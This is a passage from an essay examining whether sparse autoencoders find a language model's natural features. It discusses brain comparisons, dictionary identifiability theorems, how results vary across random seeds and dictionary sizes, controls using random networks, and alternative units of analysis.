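However, the elements describe the transformer, not the mouse. Freeman and colleagues worked out what each element responded to from the transformer's predictions, not from the gratings that the mouse saw. The transformer's task was to predict direction and rate, so it could represent them separately even if the cortex does not.

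The comparison with human brains in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a different weakness, which is that the similarity was low on average. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six vision networks. For each voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan, they then found the autoencoder unit whose responses to thousands of photographs were most similar to the voxel's. The highest similarity was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match, but each person's average over voxels was only between 0.20 and 0.29.

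These averages are too high to result only from searching many units. With 9,000 images, the best of a million unrelated units would reach a correlation of only about 0.05. But the average over all eight people, 0.24, corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance, and noise in the scans may account for some of the rest. Mao and colleagues also used each unit's value before the ReLU, the step that makes the code sparse. The result is therefore evidence that the networks and the brain respond to some of the same properties of images, but not that either has a sparse code.

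An older study of word vectors more clearly separates whether sparseness makes a description easier to read from whether it makes a better model of the brain. According to Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared sparse, non-negative vectors with dense ones from a standard matrix method. On a test of whether people could understand the coordinates, precision was 92 per cent for the sparse vectors and 46 per cent for the dense ones. The two kinds of vector were about equally good at predicting brain scans and human behaviour.

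### When the data determine the dictionary

The argument also requires that the activation vectors determine a single dictionary. Otherwise, the sparse features would depend partly on the algorithm used to find them. Researchers call a dictionary identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its elements.

Hillar and Sommer proved when this is so. Suppose that every data vector is exactly Aa, where the matrix A holds m dictionary elements in its columns and the code a has at most k nonzero coefficients. One version of their theorem has two main conditions:

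- Two different codes with at most k nonzero coefficients never produce the same vector. This is called the spark condition, and it means that no 2k elements are linearly dependent.
- For every possible set of k elements, the data contain at least k + 1 vectors that use this set, with randomly drawn coefficients.

If both conditions hold, then with probability one, any dictionary of m elements that reproduces all the data exactly with at most k coefficients per vector is the original dictionary with its elements reordered and rescaled.

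The case k = 1 shows why. Each data vector then uses a single element, so all the data lie on m lines through the origin. Any dictionary that reproduces every vector with one coefficient needs an element along each of these lines. With k = 2, the data lie on planes, and each element lies along the line where the planes containing it intersect.

In practice, the second condition is far from being met. For 100 elements with five active at a time, it requires six vectors for each of about 75 million sets, or 452 million in total. For a dictionary of 16,384 elements with 32 active, the total is about 10¹⁰¹. This many vectors is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments usually need less data than the theorem assumes.

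In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) weakened the conditions. Their version allows noise, and if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered elements is proportional to it. It also needs far fewer distinct sets of active elements. For 100 elements with five active at a time, as few as 100 sets are enough, although each set then needs so many vectors that the total rises to about 30 billion.

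Every element must still be in the same number of sets, and the sets that contain a given element must have no other element in common. A hierarchy violates the second requirement. For example, every set that contains the property "is the word 'short'" also contains the property "starts with S". The corresponding planes (or higher-dimensional spaces) then share a whole plane, and the data do not determine which direction in it belongs to "short". Because these theorems do not guarantee a unique answer where one property implies another, feature absorption is more than a side effect of a particular penalty.

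Choosing the wrong dictionary size also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the true dictionary has 100 elements and each one appears in five sets. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees recovery of at least 60 of them if a researcher uses 110 elements, but none if the researcher uses 125 or more. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, and researchers often train several dictionaries whose sizes differ by a factor of 10 or more.

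The spark condition is less of a problem in principle, since almost every matrix satisfies it if the vectors have at least 2k dimensions. But checking a given dictionary is NP-hard, and elements that only just satisfy the condition can be almost impossible to tell apart in noisy data. Barez and colleagues think strongly overlapping elements are probably unavoidable in large language models. The theorem also assumes that the data are exact sparse sums, but an autoencoder always leaves some error, and features such as the weekday circle may not be single directions.

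Even if every condition held, training might not find the best dictionary. Hillar and Sommer's theorem describes that dictionary, but they leave open when dictionary learning converges.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

A simple way to test whether the learned dictionary is unique is to train the same autoencoder twice with different random starting weights and compare the elements. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust when repeated with a second seed, but two runs can be equally accurate and equally sparse without learning the same elements.

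Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the elements that autoencoders learned from different random seeds. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 elements, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, different seeds shared only 30 per cent of them. Dictionaries also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with ReLU and an absolute-value penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even at the same level of sparseness. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

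If the same data lead to different dictionaries, either the data do not determine the dictionary or training does not find the best one. Klindt and colleagues suggest the second, because a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code. The difference between ReLU and TopK partly supports them, since it shows that the autoencoder's design matters. But a better encoder would not remove the ambiguity from hierarchies.

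The disagreement may also matter less than the 30 per cent suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each element is to reappear in another run. The stable elements carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare patterns in the surface form of the text.

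Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable elements can reflect stable structure. In artificial data whose true features occupied spaces of a few dimensions, different runs recovered the same spaces but divided them into different elements. For example, if data are spread evenly around a circle, four elements that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point. Turning all four by 30 degrees gives an equally accurate and equally sparse code, so two runs could learn different elements that span the same plane.

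Image dictionaries seem more consistent, but researchers usually hold them to a looser standard. Garfinkle and Hillar note that many algorithms learn Gabor-like elements from many sets of natural images, and they take this to suggest that the elements may be "canonical". They are describing agreement on a family of shapes, while Paulo and Belrose looked for matches between individual elements. Language model dictionaries may also look more consistent by the looser standard, since Barez and colleagues write that broad groups of related elements may be more consistent across seeds than single elements.

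Changing the network can also make a dictionary more stable. Barez and colleagues describe work that trains a language model further together with its autoencoder while keeping the dictionary elements at right angles, which makes the code unique and easier to recover. The method could help build models that are easier to interpret, but it does not show that the original model had a unique sparse code.

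The features found also vary with the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they inserted elements from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar elements already there, but others improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so they contained information it had missed.

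To test whether elements can be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary elements of the first. Many were combinations of elements from a smaller dictionary. This test is less conclusive, because dictionary learning can find sparse descriptions of almost any set of vectors, but the result fits with feature absorption. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other means or choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. They add that sparse autoencoders may be useful even if they do not find canonical units.

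### Dictionaries from networks that have learned nothing

A simple way to test the claim that interpretable elements reveal a network's own features is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers and stated the result in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A high interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that an element reflects anything the network learned.

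An experiment that Hillar and Sommer describe suggests an explanation. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16 by 16 patches of natural images to half as many numbers. The dictionary elements they learned from the compressed data looked like noise, but when they correlated each coefficient with the original patches, they found the usual Gabor functions. Since the matrix was random, the sparse structure came from the photographs, and it survived the compression well enough for dictionary learning to find it.

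A random transformer differs from a random matrix, but its input also has sparse structure. A given word always enters the network as the same vector, and most words are absent from any one passage. A dictionary element that responds to a particular word may therefore reflect the text more than the network. The 1996 model has the same limitation, since the edges it learns mainly reflect the structure of natural images.

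The control does not show that dictionaries from trained networks contain nothing else. An element for one common word could score as well on an automated measure as an element for a subject that the network recognises in several languages, although only the second requires learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares sparse autoencoders with random baselines, cites Heap and colleagues' paper under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Heap and colleagues' later title focuses more on the shortcomings of the metrics.

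Interventions should separate the two cases better, because a random network has no useful behaviour to change. For example, it does not prefer correct first letters, the behaviour Chanin and colleagues used to test the "short" element. The random-network control most weakens studies that rely only on examples and interpretability scores. Comparing sparse autoencoders with principal components or individual neurons in the same trained network, as Cunningham and colleagues did, cannot reveal the problem because the same text affects all of them.

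### Other candidates for the natural unit

The best argument for treating neurons as the natural unit is that they are part of the network's design. In a feedforward layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes matter to the computation in a way that other directions do not. The list of neurons also stays the same whatever seed or dictionary size a researcher chooses. The evidence from V1 favours neurons too, because individual neurons matched the dictionary. The main objection is that many neurons are hard to interpret. In earlier work, Klindt and colleagues found that combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single neurons, both in vision networks and in recordings of brain responses to images. Neurons also do not provide units for the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer, because its coordinates are not outputs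 of single neurons.

The best argument for subspaces, meaning groups of directions, is stability. Different runs can find the same subspace but divide it into different elements. The weekday circle also needs two dimensions, and Pospisil and Pillow's comparison of population components with single neurons in V1 also favors subspaces. But a subspace is a less specific unit than a direction. We can know that a network represents weekdays in a certain plane without knowing where each day lies in it, and a large enough subspace can contain almost anything.

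Parameter components are parts of the network's weights that each carry out a piece of its computation. The argument for them is that the weights determine how the network gets from one activation vector to the next, while a vector is only a result. Barez and colleagues make the related point that standard sparse autoencoders do not explain the transformations that produce the activations. A decomposition of the weights might also pass the random-network control more easily, because any structure it found could not come directly from the text.

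Transcoders are a step in this direction because they approximate what a layer does to its input, but the approximation is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced all the feedforward layers of an 18-layer transformer with cross-layer transcoders, which can pass information directly to several later layers. The altered network's top prediction matched the original's for only about half of the texts. In the brain, a parameter component would correspond to a group of synapses, and the V1 recordings behind the original argument do not measure synapses.
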